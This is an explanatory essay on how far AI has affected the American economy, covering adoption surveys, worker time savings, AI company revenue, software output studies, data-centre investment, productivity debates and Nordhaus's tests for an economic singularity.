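| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
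| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The Census Bureau changed the wording of its question about AI use in November 2025, and its figure almost doubled. The figure for manufacturing rose by 159%. A factory that used a chatbot to write job advertisements could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Counting workers instead of firms also raises the figure. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of the workforce. If 15% of these small firms and 90% of larger ones used AI, only 19% of all firms would use it, but those firms would employ 70% of workers. Allen thinks the estimates disagree mainly because the surveys cover different groups and weight them differently.

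That explanation is incomplete, because weighting by employment can't account for the sevenfold gap. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* weighted the old Census figures by employment and got 11%, barely more than the unweighted share, and the 78% in the table is also weighted by employment. The old Census question covered only production and only the previous two weeks, while the other survey went to senior executives, who, as Allen notes, may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

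Mint took a one-point fall in the Census Bureau's share of businesses using AI as a sign that demand was weak, but the share later rose. It had reached a quarter by December 2026, up from 18% a year earlier with the same question wording, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September. More firms can't be paying for AI than using it, so the two figures conflict. The higher one appears to come from customers of Ramp, a business payments company, who are probably not typical.

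Gallup has asked employees the same question about AI use since 2023, when 21% used it at work at least a few times a year. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that this share was 50% in February 2026, with 13% using AI daily. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) puts the figures at 53% and 16% for the third quarter. Daily use has grown by about a third since autumn 2025, while the share who use AI at all has grown much more slowly. The level of daily use is uncertain too, since NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found 23% using AI daily at work in November 2025, about twice Gallup's figure for the same season.

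Companies' use of AI has far outpaced its effect on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

### A little AI in almost every job

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes AI use as widespread but shallow. Bick and colleagues showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which they performed and which AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But for fewer than 3% of tasks, more than half of the people doing the task used AI for it. The share ranged from zero for driving a truck to 61% for reading documents to gather technical information.

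In some occupations, AI use differed widely from predictions based on workers' tasks. Only 17% of medical secretaries used AI, compared with a predicted 61%, and the researchers point to privacy rules and the seriousness of errors in such work. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI, about double the prediction.

In August 2026, according to Harvard's tracker, American workers spent 5.3% of their hours using AI and said it saved them 2.1% of all hours. By that estimate, 5.3 hours of work with AI would have taken 7.4 hours without it, so they worked 1.4 times as fast while using it. The overall gain is much smaller because people use AI for so little of their working time. Among the 40.5% of workers who use AI at work, the saving averages about 5%, which fits the self-reported productivity gain of about 5% in The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking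 Your Job Anytime Soon*.

However, people are poor judges of their own time savings. Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had sped them up. Saved time also raises output only if workers use it to produce something.

### What customers pay

Todd's favourite measure of progress is revenue, because it is the hardest to game. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew about fifteenfold over 2024 and 2025. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT less than doubled between Pew's 2024 and 2026 surveys, so most of the revenue growth must have come from customers paying more, not from new users. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, because there was not enough computing power to serve so many customers.

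Revenue could understate how much work AI does. Todd estimates that Anthropic's coding agent can do an hour-long task for 30 cents that would cost $30 if a person did it. At those prices, a dollar of revenue represents $100 of human work. But customers pay for AI because they expect it to be worth the money, and they may be wrong. A company that buys licences for all its staff adds just as much to revenue even if it finds a year later that few of them benefit. Revenue can also grow rapidly without AI being widely used. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI.

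### More code, and slightly more software

The effects of AI should appear first in software, since programmers adopted it early and the models are unusually good at their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The count may overstate the increase in output, however, because developers could also have raised it by splitting one change into two.

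The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If activity rose by the full 180%, each release involved more than twice as much of it as before. Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so much of the extra software may have found few users.

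Releases may have grown less than code because people still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth building. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, make the general point that speeding up a task does little for a firm if the bottleneck lies elsewhere. Still, a gain as large as the 30% rise in releases would be extraordinary if it happened across the whole economy.

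### Data centres, share prices and productivity

AI's clearest effect on the economy so far comes from the investment needed to build it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the American economy would have developed without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that paid for imported equipment. Imports don't add to GDP, so the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total increase in GDP to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by around 0.3 percentage points.

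These effects come from spending, and would be the same if the data centres never ran a useful model. Furman left productivity out of the calculation. He thinks there are also signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large".

The debate is about labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which has recently grown by around 2.5% a year in the United States. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that the benefits of AI started to appear in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had seen no effect in the national figures but changed his mind in March 2026, after statisticians revised them sharply upwards.

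Others think the timing is wrong for AI to explain the pickup in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the pickup mostly began before generative AI had spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms were using their existing resources. Soto and colleagues found faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends in those industries had stayed fairly constant over time.

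The workers' own estimates also suggest a modest effect. If they had turned the whole 2.1% saving into extra output, it would have added just under 0.6 points a year since ChatGPT's launch. That is less than a quarter of recent productivity growth, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide it. Technological unemployment, which Vinge listed among the signs of a singularity, has not arrived either. Carollo and colleagues describe the effects on jobs so far as small and somewhat mixed.

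### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), defines a singularity as economic growth of more than 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in just under four years, so his threshold is close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

In his model, people and machines produce everything, and only the machines improve. Output then grows at the rate

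g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

Here g is the yearly growth rate, Y is output, K is the amount of capital, A is its quality and L is labour. The weight α is capital's share of income. If the quality of capital improves by 10% a year, its amount grows by 3% and the workforce stays the same, output grows by 5.2% a year when α is 0.4 and by 10.4% when α is 0.8. Faster growth also funds more machines, which raises g(K) and speeds up growth further.

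Whether growth accelerates depends on whether α rises, which depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above one, better machines take over more and more of production, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below one, the work that still needs people eventually limits growth, as in Tadepalli's model. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. It passed 20% a year around when capital's share passed 80%.

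Nordhaus derived six tests from this and applied them to American data. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* gave new results for three of them.

| Test | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Weakly positive | Strong evidence |
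| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Not tracked |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Weakly positive | Mild to strong evidence |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, even going by the positive results. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100.

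"Strong evidence" in the last column means only that an indicator's latest values are unusually high compared with its level in 2010. The Stanford researchers use data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator normally fluctuates. An indicator that has been rising steadily for decades will eventually pass this test even if nothing new has happened. Capital's share, which the researchers say "continues its historical upward trend", is an example. A continuing trend is not a discontinuity, though it is compatible with a slow approach to Nordhaus's singularity.

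A Stanford lab tracks twelve indicators of a transformation. Six are neutral, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth. Four give mild evidence of a transformation and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". It dropped the test comparing capital with output because it is unclear which of the two a transformation would make grow faster. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster, but the Stanford researchers think highly automated production might eventually get more output from each unit of capital.

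### An ordinary lag, or overstated abilities?

If AI is as capable as the tests suggest, its small effect on the economy needs an explanation. One explanation is the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect with any normal technology. According to Rinehart (2026), American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until about 1920, and the switch was not complete until the 1940s. Measured productivity can even fall at first, because firms spend time reorganising, and statisticians count those hours but not the better organisation that results. Productivity rises later, when the gains arrive, a pattern economists call a J-curve.

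The other explanation is that the models are less useful than one would expect from their scores. Productivity growth would be low in either case, so differences between workers are better evidence. Bick and colleagues found that within most occupations some people use AI and most don't, although they do similar work and could use similar tools. People with at least six months' experience use it for more of their tasks. This favours a lag, since experience wouldn't help if the models couldn't do the work. But people who find AI useful are also the most likely to keep using it for six months, so selection may explain part of the pattern.

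The software results are partly evidence against this. Programmers face few of the obstacles that slow hospitals down, and they have adopted AI enthusiastically, yet the number of software releases rose far less than the amount of code written. Some of that gap could close as firms reorganise how they review and test software. If it doesn't, coding activity was a poor measure of what AI contributes.

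fasterplease, in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, puts the delay down to trust. But firms can have good reasons for distrust. Even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index falls short of a professional's standard on more than half of its projects, so a client has to check every one. Some of what looks like slow adoption is therefore a correct judgement about reliability, which is itself an ability that the models lack. The two explanations overlap more than the argument between them suggests.

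Much of the economic evidence is also older than the abilities in question. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, before that year's strongest models were available, and no firm has had time to reorganise itself around a model that is a few months old. These data are good evidence that AI had not transformed the economy by mid-2026, but they are of little use for judging what the models of late 2026 can do.

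Without a time limit, a lag can explain almost any result. Electric motors took about thirty years to overtake steam, and a lag that long for AI would last until the early 2050s. Soto and colleagues suggest checking earlier whether productivity in the industries most exposed to AI is pulling further ahead of the rest. If AI use in those industries keeps deepening for several years and the gap doesn't widen, a lag will be a much less plausible explanation.
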